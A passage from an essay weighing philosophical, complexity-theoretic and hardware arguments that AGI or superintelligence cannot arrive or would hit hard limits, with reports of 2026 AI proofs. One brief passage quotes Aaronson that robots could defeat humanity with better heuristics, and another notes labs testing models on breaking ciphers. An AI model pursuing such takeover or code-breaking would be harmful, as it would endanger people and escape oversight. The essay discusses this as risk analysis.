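4. No mathematics can model a complex system well enough to predict what it will do.

If these steps hold, nobody can build a machine as intelligent as a person, so nobody can build a more intelligent one either.

Landgrebe and Smith define a complex system as one with several properties that make it hard to model. Averages of its behavior lose essential information. A casino needs to know only a roulette wheel's long-run averages, but no average of someone's past conversations gives the right reply to a question about her divorce. The system's behavior also depends on more than the last step or two. For example, what a customer means by "the usual" may depend on an order placed years ago. They say that any approximate model of such a system will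 also drift away from reality exponentially fast. If an error doubled every second, an initial error of one part in a billion would swamp the prediction in thirty seconds.

Rapaport's main complaint about premise 4 is that Landgrebe and Smith never prove it. They say they mean impossibility in the sense of the halting problem, but they derive no contradiction like the one that rules out Oracle. At most, they show that no *known* mathematics is adequate. They grant that mathematicians will discover new kinds of model, but appeal to Werner Heisenberg and Richard Feynman, who thought a big enough revolution would never come. Rapaport replies that people before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about calculus. He also points out that Landgrebe and Smith cite a textbook on complex systems that describes them as algorithmic.

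Premise 3 is weaker still. Rapaport distinguishes simulating a system, which means producing the same outputs from the same inputs, from emulating it, which means also going through the same steps. One librarian might order books by inserting each into its place on the shelf, and another by sorting them into piles and merging the piles, but both end up with the same shelf. AGI requires only simulation. It doesn't need to match any particular person, since human intelligence covers a range and a machine has only to fall within it. Identical twins who hear different conversations will soon think different thoughts, but neither becomes less intelligent as a result. An imperfect model of a brain could likewise diverge from the original without becoming less intelligent.

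Landgrebe and Smith also require of machines a precision that people do not have. They want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, while Rapaport asks only that the cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers do. He argues that people have to act on partial models of the world, because a mind that took account of everything would be too overwhelmed to act. Engineers do not need complete models either. They built steam engines and computers, which Landgrebe and Smith themselves list among the things that defy complete mathematical analysis.

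Unlike an argument about consciousness, this one can be tested against performance, and some of its predictions have fared badly. Landgrebe and Smith held that nobody could begin to collect the data needed to train a network that responds appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport thought in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably already responded that way. His own assessment, that language models only appear to reason and plan and that AGI would probably need to combine them with older, rule-based methods, has dated too. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis is hard to describe as merely apparent reasoning, but Claude did work with Lean, a rule-based checker, much as Rapaport suggested.

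### Jaeger and colleagues on what matters to an organism

A more recent paper, *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) by Johannes Jaeger, Anna Riedl, John Vervaeke and two co-authors, argues from biology that agency and cognition in living things are fundamentally not computational. They say an algorithm works in a "small world", where someone has already defined the problem and what is relevant to it, whereas organisms live in a "large world" and have to work out what is relevant before they can solve a problem. They call this process relevance realization.

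Suppose someone doing her accounts smells smoke. She gets up at once, though smoke is not part of the task. A program would do the same only if it had a rule for noticing what matters. That rule would need a list of things to look out for, another rule would have to determine what goes on the list, and so on. Jaeger and his colleagues think organisms escape this regress because they must constantly rebuild themselves to stay alive. Sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium will fall apart without it. A computer does not have to keep itself in existence, so nothing matters to it in this way.

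If this claim about intelligence were right, there would be something important that no program could do. The regress was a serious difficulty for early AI, in which programmers wrote the rules by hand. Trained networks learn what to attend to from examples, so they never need a complete list. Jaeger and his colleagues can answer that people chose the examples and the training goal, so the machine has only borrowed its sense of what matters. But a borrowed sense may be good enough. An AI that has learned from human writing that smoke means fire can react to smoke, even though it has nothing to lose in a fire.

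Present systems give the argument some support. GPT-6.2 Astra has trouble working out what its users want. Alpöge chose the direction even for work on a mathematical conjecture, which is about as small a world as there is because the question and the rules are fixed in advance. But these could equally be the weaknesses of a technology that is still improving quickly. The argument does not show that learned judgments of relevance must remain worse than human ones.

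### The Chinese room and biological naturalism

John Searle's objection would stand even if computers became better than people at everything. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the characters the rules specify, and passes them back. The rules are so good that his answers read like those of a native speaker. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a program works only on the form of symbols, not their meaning.

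The most common reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man inside does not. Searle answered that if he memorized the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still understand no Chinese. Others suggested connecting the program to a robot with cameras and limbs, to tie its symbols to the things they stand for. Searle thought this would only send more symbols into the room. Others proposed that the program imitate each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replied that a man opening and closing the valves of a vast network of water pipes could do that too, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

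Philosophers still disagree about who is right, but the thought experiment assumes that the room performs perfectly. If someone passed in a request for a way to break into a bank's computers, the room would return working instructions, and a thief could use them to empty an account whether or not the room had understood the request.

This is also why the AI proofs do not count against Searle. He could accept that the room might produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Lean's checker works much as he does in the room, applying rules to symbols by their form. People, too, have now accepted mathematics that they don't understand. The physicists who approved the Yang–Mills proof said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said nobody yet knows why the Riemann hypothesis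 is true. Unlike Searle in the room, they know what the symbols mean, but they lack an explanation. People can still rely on the theorems before anyone has explained them.

Searle regarded the brain as a biological machine that produces consciousness much as the stomach produces digestion, a view he called biological naturalism. On this view, simulating a brain doesn't make the simulation conscious, just as simulating a storm doesn't make it wet. Rapaport objects that some simulations are real instances of what they simulate, especially when the original process handles information, as when a calculator adds numbers by imitating a clerk's addition.

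The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a newer form of the view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He suggests that consciousness depends on being alive, and in particular on the brain's continual regulation of the body, which would make AI unlikely to become conscious on its present path. He separates consciousness from intelligence and warns against inferring one from the other. His argument matters greatly for how people should treat AI systems, but it does not imply any limit on what they can do.

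### Matching the brain without copying it

The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remarked in the 1970s that people can fly without understanding feathers. Porcelain is a closer parallel, because Europeans had samples of it and wanted to copy them. Guest and colleagues recount how European governments sent spies to China and entrepreneurs tried glass, soapstone and animal bones. In 1708 an alchemist, Johann Böttger, made true porcelain in Saxony. In 1794 Josiah Spode used a different recipe, which included ash from cattle bones, to make bone china that was whiter and thinner than the other kinds. Guest and colleagues use the story to warn that a mind is not a substance, and that a model doesn't explain the brain just because it resembles it in some respects. That is a fair warning to scientists who want to understand thinking, but someone who only wants the results of thinking can produce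 them in a different way.

No observation of human behavior seems able to prove that the brain does something uncomputable, because everything a person says and does in a lifetime is finite, and a large enough table could reproduce it. The evidence would have to come from inside the brain. Researchers would need a well-tested theory of a process there that no Turing machine can simulate, and experiments showing that people reason worse when a drug or an injury blocks it. Conversely, a simulation built from the wiring and chemistry of an animal's brain would be strong evidence that computation is enough if it behaved as the animal does.

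Forecasters could learn more from a test of Jaeger's claim. Researchers could let an AI system decide which questions in a scientific field are worth asking, then have experts compare its choices with those of human scientists without knowing which were which. If such systems kept choosing badly as they grew more powerful, while solving almost any problem people set them, that would be the best evidence yet that computers lack some part of human intelligence.

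## What complexity theory says about building and limiting intelligence

A computer could in principle do everything a brain does but still need longer than the age of the universe to do it. Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how quickly the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. Skeptics draw two arguments from it. One is that nobody can feasibly make a humanlike AI by training it on data. The other is that many important problems are so hard that a far more intelligent mind would get only slightly further with them than people do.

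### Problems that are easy to check but hard to solve

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains the field's central question in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Suppose Facebook wants to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, because it contains only 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a much faster way to find one than trying every possible group of 300, and there are far too many to try.

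NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems that it can also solve quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. If the number of steps grows as 2ⁿ instead, it doubles each time *n* increases by one.

A fast method for any one of tens of thousands of NP problems would give fast methods for all of NP. These problems include the Facebook problem, the courier's shortest round (usually called the travelling salesman problem) and satisfiability, or SAT. SAT asks whether some choice of "yes" or "no" for each item meets every condition. A host solves a tiny SAT problem when choosing guests, knowing that Ann will come only with Bob and that Bob refuses to meet Carol. A problem at least as hard as these is NP-hard. Most researchers believe that NP-hard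 problems have no fast solution, or in symbols that P ≠ NP, but nobody had proved it by early December 2026. Claims that a problem is intractable usually depend on this belief.

### Van Rooij's theorem about learning from human data

Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij, the critics of makeism, also believe they have a mathematical proof that it must fail. In 2024 van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw examples from a source that pairs situations with things people did in them. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A*, no longer than a set limit, that meets the condition

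Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation from the same source, *n* is the length of its description, *B* is the set of all possible behaviors, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviors that suit the situation. The fraction is the chance that a behavior picked at random would be suitable, so the program has to beat random choice by a margin ε. If 5 of 100 possible replies to a greeting are acceptable, random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and a program that succeeds 6% of the time might be good enough. The margin can shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than the inverse of a fixed power of *n*. Dr. Ingenia's method needs to work on only a reasonable share of attempts.

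This is a very low standard for "humanlike", so a proof that nobody can reach it would be impressive. The proof is a reduction, which turns a method for solving one problem into a method for solving another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. Its solver gets a source of examples, each a string of bits with a yes-or-no answer, and a promise that either some short, efficient program predicts the answers perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to find out which is true. The reduction works roughly as follows.

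1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give her the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings in place of situations and the answers in place of behaviors.
3. If a perfect program exists, her method will often enough find a program that clearly beats chance.
4. If no such program exists, nothing her method produces can clearly beat chance.
5. Testing her programs on fresh examples therefore shows which half of the promise is true.
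6. So a fast method for AI-by-Learning would be a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, and complexity theorists have good reason to think that there isn't one.

*Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* concludes in its abstract that creating systems with humanlike or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and that any AI built in the short run is at best a decoy. Van Rooij called human-level AGI "impossible" in the trade magazine Computable.

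### Guerzhoy's objection

The weak point is the second step. Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof uses one symbol for two different sources of examples. When van Rooij and her colleagues introduce the problem, the examples come from human behavior, but in the proof they come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Dr. Ingenia's method might work on human behavior and fail on the strings from Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case its success would imply nothing about Perfect-vs-Chance.

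The proof does establish that no method can learn every rule that a short, fast program could follow, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. A cryptographic hash function, for example, turns any text into a string that looks random. The rule is short and fixed, but nobody can feasibly work it out from examples. People's replies to "good morning", however, follow patterns that a program can learn.

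Guerzhoy also shows that the argument implies that some feasible learning tasks are intractable. The proof still works if "human behavior" is replaced with "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection, yet in 2012 a neural network learned to label those photographs well. By the same reasoning, it would even be intractable to learn to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than medium gray.

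Van Rooij and her colleagues consider it important that they allow only sources of examples that a computer can sample efficiently. But this restriction excludes very little, and it doesn't exclude the hash function. They also present their result as a lower bound, arguing that real engineers face more difficulties than Dr. Ingenia does. Guerzhoy replies that they made Dr. Ingenia's task easier in some ways but didn't rule out having made it harder in others. She has to cope with every source of examples, while a real engineer has to cope with only one.

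Repairing the proof would require defining human behavior mathematically and then showing that behavior defined that way is hard to learn. A learning method also has built-in assumptions, and the right ones can make a hopeless search easy. The network that learned ImageNet, for example, had a structure well suited to natural images. *Neerlandistiek*'s 2024 report on a talk by van Rooij gives the theorem with a qualification of this kind, stating that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

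A defender might look for human behavior that is as unpredictable as a hash function. People can encrypt a message by hand with a secret list of random numbers, and no AI could learn to predict the result without seeing the list. But no person could predict it without the list either, so failing to do so would not make the AI less humanlike. And when people follow a complicated procedure that others have written down, the training data may contain that procedure.

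The low standard that made the theorem look strong also weakens van Rooij's reading of it, because present chatbots give suitable replies in ordinary conversation far more often than random strings of words would. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about how the computation needed for learning grows as situations get longer, but it is good evidence that human behavior is not one of the unlearnable cases. Guerzhoy argues only that van Rooij and her colleagues have not proved AGI unlearnable, without claiming to prove it learnable. Their theorem also concerns only learning from examples of human behavior, whereas an AI can also learn by practicing against a proof checker or a chess program.

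### Walsh and Naam on the ceiling

The second argument is compatible with the view that people may build a very intelligent AI. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh expected one within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. One of his reasons was that "even exponential improvements are no match for computational complexity". If computers double in speed every two years, the courier who compares every possible order would have to wait about nine years for a computer that handles twenty-one stops as quickly as today's handles twenty.

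Walsh grants that complexity results mostly concern the worst case, and that AI relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. He replies that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman mind will be unable to find good approximate solutions to some classes of problems. He also points out that endless improvement need not add up to much. If each gain in intelligence is half the size of the one before, a system can go on improving forever without reaching twice its original level.

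The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam applied complexity theory to the design of AI itself, in two posts that the pseudonymous writer Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam compares designing a mind to computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard because the work grows so steeply with their size. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can design a mind only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team. That mind would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it, so there would be no runaway growth in intelligence.

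This arithmetic contradicts its starting point, because the same rule would let the team at level 1 design only a mind at level 1, but Naam assumes that it built one at level 2. In the second post, he uses a reader's model in which a designer at level 1 can create a mind at level 2, which can then create one at level √8, or about 2.83. Its successors reach about 3.36 and 3.67, and the sequence approaches 4 but never reaches it. Naam is right that this kind of growth levels off, but the limit is four times the level of the whole team that built the first AI, which offers little reassurance. Gwern adds that an AI would never have to settle for a successor 70% as good as itself, because it could make an equally good copy.

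### Gwern's reconstruction of the argument

Neither Walsh nor Naam spells out how computational hardness would keep AI from changing the world, so Gwern supplies the missing argument in eight steps.

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. So the best agent solves only slightly larger tasks than the others.
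4. Solving a slightly larger task brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent makes little difference in the long run.
7. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference.
8. So the arrival of intelligent AI makes little difference.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but considers each of the first five questionable or false.

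### Worst cases and typical cases

The first two premises are based on a confusion of the worst case with the typical one. If P ≠ NP, no fast method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem exactly. Most cases may still be easy, and so may finding an answer slightly short of perfect.

| Problem | Difficulty in the worst case | What computers have done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Travelling salesman | NP-hard | Found the shortest tour of 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest |
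| SAT | NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and as hard as anything there | Solved a truck-planning problem with about 927,000 variables and 11.3 million conditions |
| Go | Possibly harder than anything in NP | Beaten every human player |
| Finding a proof of limited length | NP-complete | Proved hundreds of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove |

The number of possible orders for 85,900 cities has more than 386,000 digits, so the computer didn't compare them all. The gap between theory and practice is just as wide for approximate answers. In 1976 two researchers independently found a fast method that guarantees a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest, provided that no detour is shorter than the direct road. William Gasarch, who writes Computational Complexity with Fortnow, recounts that theorists didn't improve the guarantee until 2020, and then only by one part in 10³⁶.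 By then the 1.9-million-city tour was already within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. A clever program can do much better than the guarantee on real maps because it can use their patterns, while the guarantee has to hold for every possible map.

AI can look for better shortcuts too. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe SATLUTION, a system in which language models rewrite entire SAT-solving programs containing tens of thousands of lines of code. Walsh said we might have to program superhuman AI "painfully ourselves", but AI systems can now do at least some of that work.

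Skeptics have chosen examples that undercut their own arguments. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, so people who work on hard problems need never fear running out of work. He mentioned chess and Go as games that computers had already mastered, but as Gwern observes, those games are hard in the same sense that was supposed to keep mathematics beyond computers' reach. Computers have since made progress in mathematics too. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to more than 370 open problems. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, its model had tried about 4,000, using around three hours' worth of heavy computation on each. The model solved only roughly 10% of the problems it tried, but that doesn't show how many would be too hard for a better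 model.

Fortnow recalls a joke from 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven problems. The joke was that anyone who proved P = NP would win all seven million, because a fast method for NP problems could find the other six proofs. AI has since begun to find mathematical proofs without a general method for NP problems. Fortnow asks what such a method would let people do, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means.

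### Problems that are hard in the typical case too

Codes are the exception because their designers want the typical case to be hard. A good cipher uses keys picked at random, so doing well on easy examples doesn't help a codebreaker. If such ciphers are as strong as cryptographers think, a superintelligence would be little better than people at breaking them by calculation, but their strength is not settled. Aaronson noticed that cryptography was conspicuously missing from OpenAI's results, and heard that AI companies had begun discreetly testing whether their newest models could break important ciphers.

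A proof that a problem is hard rules out one way of reaching a goal, but an intelligent agent would look for others. Even an unbreakable cipher can be bypassed. The documents that Edward Snowden leaked about the National Security Agency show that its spies rarely needed to solve the hard problem behind a cipher. They intercepted computers in the mail and planted bugs in them, stole keys, tapped cables and put secret weaknesses into commercial software. Gwern counts such evasion among the ways around complexity. Similarly, a warehouse robot that sees poorly can do its job if someone paints white lines on the floor.

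The best support for Walsh comes from the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed and an OpenAI model proved in October 2026, too late for Walsh to have known of the proof. Genewein and colleagues observed that few proofs rule out good approximate solutions, and this one provides the basis for many more. The conjecture concerns long lists of equations, each of which fixes the difference between two unknowns. Even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, it is NP-hard to find values that satisfy just 1%. It follows that, for many practical problems, guaranteeing an answer even slightly better than existing methods do is also NP-hard.

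One such problem is to split a group of people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible end up on opposite sides. A known method always separates at least 88% as many pairs as the best split would. If P ≠ NP, no superintelligence will ever find a fast method with a noticeably better guarantee. So Walsh was right that heuristics have limits of their own. But these limits apply to what a method can guarantee for every group, and a good program may do much better than 88% on a particular group. People face the same limits, so we can't infer from the theorem how far ahead of people an AI could get.

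### Speed, resources and small advantages

Whether premise 3 holds depends on how steeply the work grows with the size of the problem. Complexity theory ignores how long each step takes, so two solvers can face the same growth even if one is a thousand times faster. If every extra item doubles the work, the faster solver can handle only about ten more items in the same time, and the premise is roughly true. If the work grows with the square of the size, as in Naam's own example of designing a mind, the faster solver can handle problems more than thirty times as large.

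Gwern quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who argues that P ≠ NP would limit brains as much as computers, so it is irrelevant to the difference between them. In his view, robots could defeat humanity if they had "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave people, even if they couldn't solve every NP problem quickly.

An agent can also use more computing power, which Naam's model doesn't allow for. Animal brains give some idea of what this can achieve despite diminishing returns. A mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human about 113 times as many as a cat, yet nobody would say a mouse is 284 times as smart as a fly. Each improvement in intelligence took more neurons than the last, but evolution still produced a species that came to dominate the planet. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, however, so neuron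 count alone doesn't explain human dominance.

The fourth and fifth premises are about rewards, which complexity theory doesn't address. In a contest, a small advantage can be decisive. When Gwern compared the chess program Komodo with Magnus Carlsen at his peak, their ratings implied that Komodo would win about 94% of single games and about 99.8% of five-game matches. A shipping company that plans its routes 1% or 2% better than its rivals also has a major advantage, because its profit margin is only a few percent.

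These examples refute the premises as general rules, but they don't establish the opposite. Chess is a closed contest where nothing interferes as the better player's edge accumulates, but a shipping company that grows too powerful will attract regulators, and its rivals can copy its software. Gwern is right that the argument fails if any one premise is false, but refuting an argument that AI will make little difference doesn't show that it will make a large one. The size of the difference depends on how rewards grow with ability at particular tasks, and Gwern concedes that anyone who wants to set limits to AI would need a much more detailed analysis of those links.

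### What AI proved about complexity in 2026

Until the fall of 2026, anyone who wanted to argue that AI would run into hard problems could point to a well-stocked list of conjectures about which problems were hard. AI refuted several of them within weeks. The most important was the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve SAT with up to three variables in each condition grows as 2^(*cn*), where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some fixed positive number. On October 26 OpenAI published a method whose running time is about

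2^(*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*))

apart from a constant factor in the exponent. Anthropic published its own refutation within hours. The fraction log log *n* / √(log *n*) eventually falls below any fixed *c*, so the hypothesis is false. But it falls extremely slowly. With a million variables, and leaving out the constant, the bound is still about 2^967,000, compared with 2^1,000,000 for trying every possible combination.

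Fortnow predicts that this method will never beat the programs already in use, and Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own paper disclaims any bearing on solving formulas in practice. The method also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting it as a SAT problem adds too many variables. The best exact methods still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside his field, while Ryan Williams of MIT thought the result could lead to much more efficient computing in many areas.

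Two other refutations had even smaller practical effects. An Anthropic model found a way to search a list of *n* numbers for three that add up to zero in at most *n*^1.9992 steps. Experts had believed that no method could substantially beat *n*². For a list of a million numbers, the improvement is about 1% fewer steps. The model also found a similarly slight improvement for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places on a map.

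These results matter more as evidence about expert opinion. Gasarch had believed all three conjectures, partly because so many people had tried and failed to find faster methods. Such failures now look like weaker evidence, and some of the evidence that P ≠ NP is of this kind. But on Computational Complexity, Gasarch gave another reason to believe P ≠ NP, which the other conjectures lacked. If SAT had a fast solution, so would every other problem in NP, and that seems too good to be true.

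AI also proved that some limits are real. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations that use only additions and multiplications. Leslie Valiant posed the question in 1979. It concerns the permanent of a table of numbers. If a table uses ones and zeros to show which workers can do which jobs, its permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The determinant, *ad* − *bc*, differs only in a sign, and computers can calculate it quickly even for huge tables. The proofs show that no scheme of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent quickly for huge tables, so even a superintelligence won't find one.

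This is a real but narrow limit on any intelligence. Computers can do things that such schemes can't, like inspecting the individual digits of a number, so VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply P ≠ NP. Varun Kanade of Oxford thought the proofs might bring researchers closer to proving P ≠ NP, though probably not without new approaches, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорыв после 47 лет поисков*.

Another proved limit applies to multiplying matrices, the tables of numbers that neural networks multiply constantly. The schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications for two tables with *n* rows and columns. By August 2026, after more than fifty years of work, researchers and AI had brought the exponent down to about 2.371. OpenAI's models lowered it to 2.25 in October, and in November they proved that methods using only ordinary arithmetic cannot lower it further. With 10,000 rows, the schoolbook method needs a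 trillion multiplications, while the proved minimum is only about half a billion multiplications or divisions. A limit can therefore exist and still be very far beyond what anyone does now. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) cautions that whether the faster method will save computing power in practice depends on how well it runs on real hardware.

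OpenAI's models settled two questions about linear programming at about the same time. Linear programming finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as a bakery's most profitable mix of bread and cake when flour and oven time are scarce. The permitted plans form a solid with flat faces, and the best plan is at one of its corners. The usual method moves along the edges from corner to corner. One result disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path of edges always joins any two corners. This means that on some solids, every method that moves along the edges may need a very long path. The other result was a "strongly polynomial" algorithm for linear programming. It is fast even in the worst case, and its number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have.

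The limit thus applied only to one method of solving the problem. But neither result greatly changes what an AI can do. Linear programming has been known to be in P since 1979, and companies solve enormous linear programs every day.

Walsh allowed that machines beyond traditional models of computation might escape these limits. Quantum computers are the obvious candidate, but a result from November makes them a less promising way to escape the limits in general. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that quantum computers never have an exponential advantage on random data, which almost never contain the hidden patterns these computers exploit. They may still have a huge advantage where such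 patterns exist.

P versus NP remains open. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", because it would have to show that every possible fast program fails, including every neural network. Root.cz reports that after the November results, Aaronson said he felt for the first time that a proof might not be far off. A proof that P ≠ NP would barely change forecasts of AI risk, because nearly everyone already assumes it. A practical method for solving NP problems would matter much more, because it would break most encryption, remove the main obstacle that Naam and Walsh describe, and leave van Rooij's theorem with no practical force. But even if P = NP, a method that counts as fast in theory might be too slow for anyone to use.

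## How far hardware and physics limit machine intelligence

Complexity theory measures how many steps a computation takes, but running those steps also requires hardware and electricity. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for getting large AI models to run on less hardware. In December 2025 he argued that hardware had almost reached its limits, and that neither AGI nor superintelligence would ever arrive.

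### Dettmers's argument that computation is physical

Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), criticizes people who discuss superintelligence for treating computing as an abstract idea. A real chip has to bring pieces of information together before it can combine them. Smaller transistors have made combining them very fast and energy-efficient, but moving them still takes time and energy, and he says the amount grows with the square of the distance. His evidence is the cache, a store of data close to a chip's arithmetic circuits. A chip's larger caches are slower than its smaller ones, even though they use the same technology, because their data has further to travel. Memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. Designers could easily add more arithmetic circuits, but these would stand idle until data reached them.

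Dettmers also holds that linear progress needs exponential resources. Suppose each equal improvement in a model takes ten times as much computation as the one before. If computation becomes ten times cheaper between improvements, every improvement costs the same, say $100 million. If it stops getting cheaper, the next improvement costs $1 billion and the one after that $10 billion. Dettmers thinks AI benefited from falling computation prices for years but no longer does.

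Dettmers says that graphics chips (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in AI, stopped improving much in performance per cost around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers could add only once, such as faster memory and shorter numbers. A chip that stores a number in 8 bits instead of 16 can move twice as many numbers over the same wires, and 4 bits doubles that again, but few bits are left to remove. Dettmers expected the gains from better arrangements of chips in racks and data centers to run out in 2026 or 2027. That left "maybe one, maybe two more years" of scaling, meaning progress from training larger models with more computation.

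On this view, recursive self-improvement would also fail. An AI that designs AI needs resources like any other researcher, and Dettmers thinks it would find little to improve because the chips, the software that runs finished models and the transformer (the network design behind most language models) are all close to the best that physics allows. In his view, a superintelligence could fill gaps in what AI can do but not advance the frontier.

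Dettmers compares the limits on machines to those on the brain. An animal can have only as many neurons as its diet can feed, and he argues that a pregnant woman could not supply enough energy for a fetus with a larger brain. MIRI instead attributed the limit on human brain size to the birth canal. Dettmers's explanation may be better, but it doesn't help his case about machines, because a data center can draw on a power station.

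He had gone further in forum comments from around 2020, when he was a doctoral student. Chipmakers cannot build structures smaller than atoms, a surface can shed only so much heat, and signals cannot travel faster than light. He predicted that computers would reach these limits within a couple of years and fall "very, very far short" of the brain. He wrote that a hundredfold gain in capability was realistic and that better-designed networks might add another ten- to hundredfold. After that, he saw hope only in quantum computers. But by AGI he meant a system that never makes silly mistakes that a competent person would avoid. If AGI could make such mistakes and only had to solve problems better than people on average, he no longer called it impossible. Forecasts of catastrophe require only this weaker form of AGI, since an AI that sometimes makes silly mistakes could still be dangerous.

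### Fu's reply that the hardware is underused

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, answered Dettmers within days. He also leads the team at Together AI that writes kernels, the low-level programs that tell a GPU how to do its arithmetic. According to the summary of his essay in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), large training runs often use only about 20% of the chips' arithmetic capacity, and running finished models for customers often uses less than 10%. Fu thinks that designing software and hardware together could recover much of the unused capacity.

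Perfect use of the chips would make training five times as fast. But the computation in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so this gain equals only about fourteen months of growth. Dettmers would also predict some of the low utilization, since circuits sit idle while they wait for data. Fu's figures therefore show room to improve, but they don't refute the claim that the room is limited.

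Fu's other point, that models lag behind hardware, is harder to answer. Companies need time to install chips and train on them, so the models of late 2025 were trained on older hardware, and it was not yet known what clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest GPUs could produce. A plateau in those models would be weak evidence about the limits of the newer chips.

Dettmers and Fu debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (January 2026) and agreed on a good deal. Both expected AI's effects to come from widespread use and urged people to use AI agents. Fu said agents could already help with writing GPU kernels, which he called "final boss" work. If Fu is right, AI can already improve the software that Dettmers considered nearly finished.

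### What the laws of physics allow

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. The minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, it comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. That would pay for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

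Present chips use far more energy than this minimum. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about 700 watts and can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. At Landauer's limit, that is enough energy for more than 200 million erasures. If an operation needs only a few thousand erasures, the chip uses tens of thousands of times more energy than the limit requires. The limit applies only to erasing information, so a "reversible" computer, which never discards information, could in principle use less energy than the limit, though nobody has built a practical one.

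Two other limits are even more remote. The Bremermann limit is the maximum rate at which a given mass can process information, about 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. The Bekenstein bound is the most information that a region of a given size and energy can hold, about 3 × 10⁴² bits for something with the size and mass of a brain. Both limits are much too high to keep AI near the human level, although fundamental physics comes first in Genewein and colleagues' table of limits.

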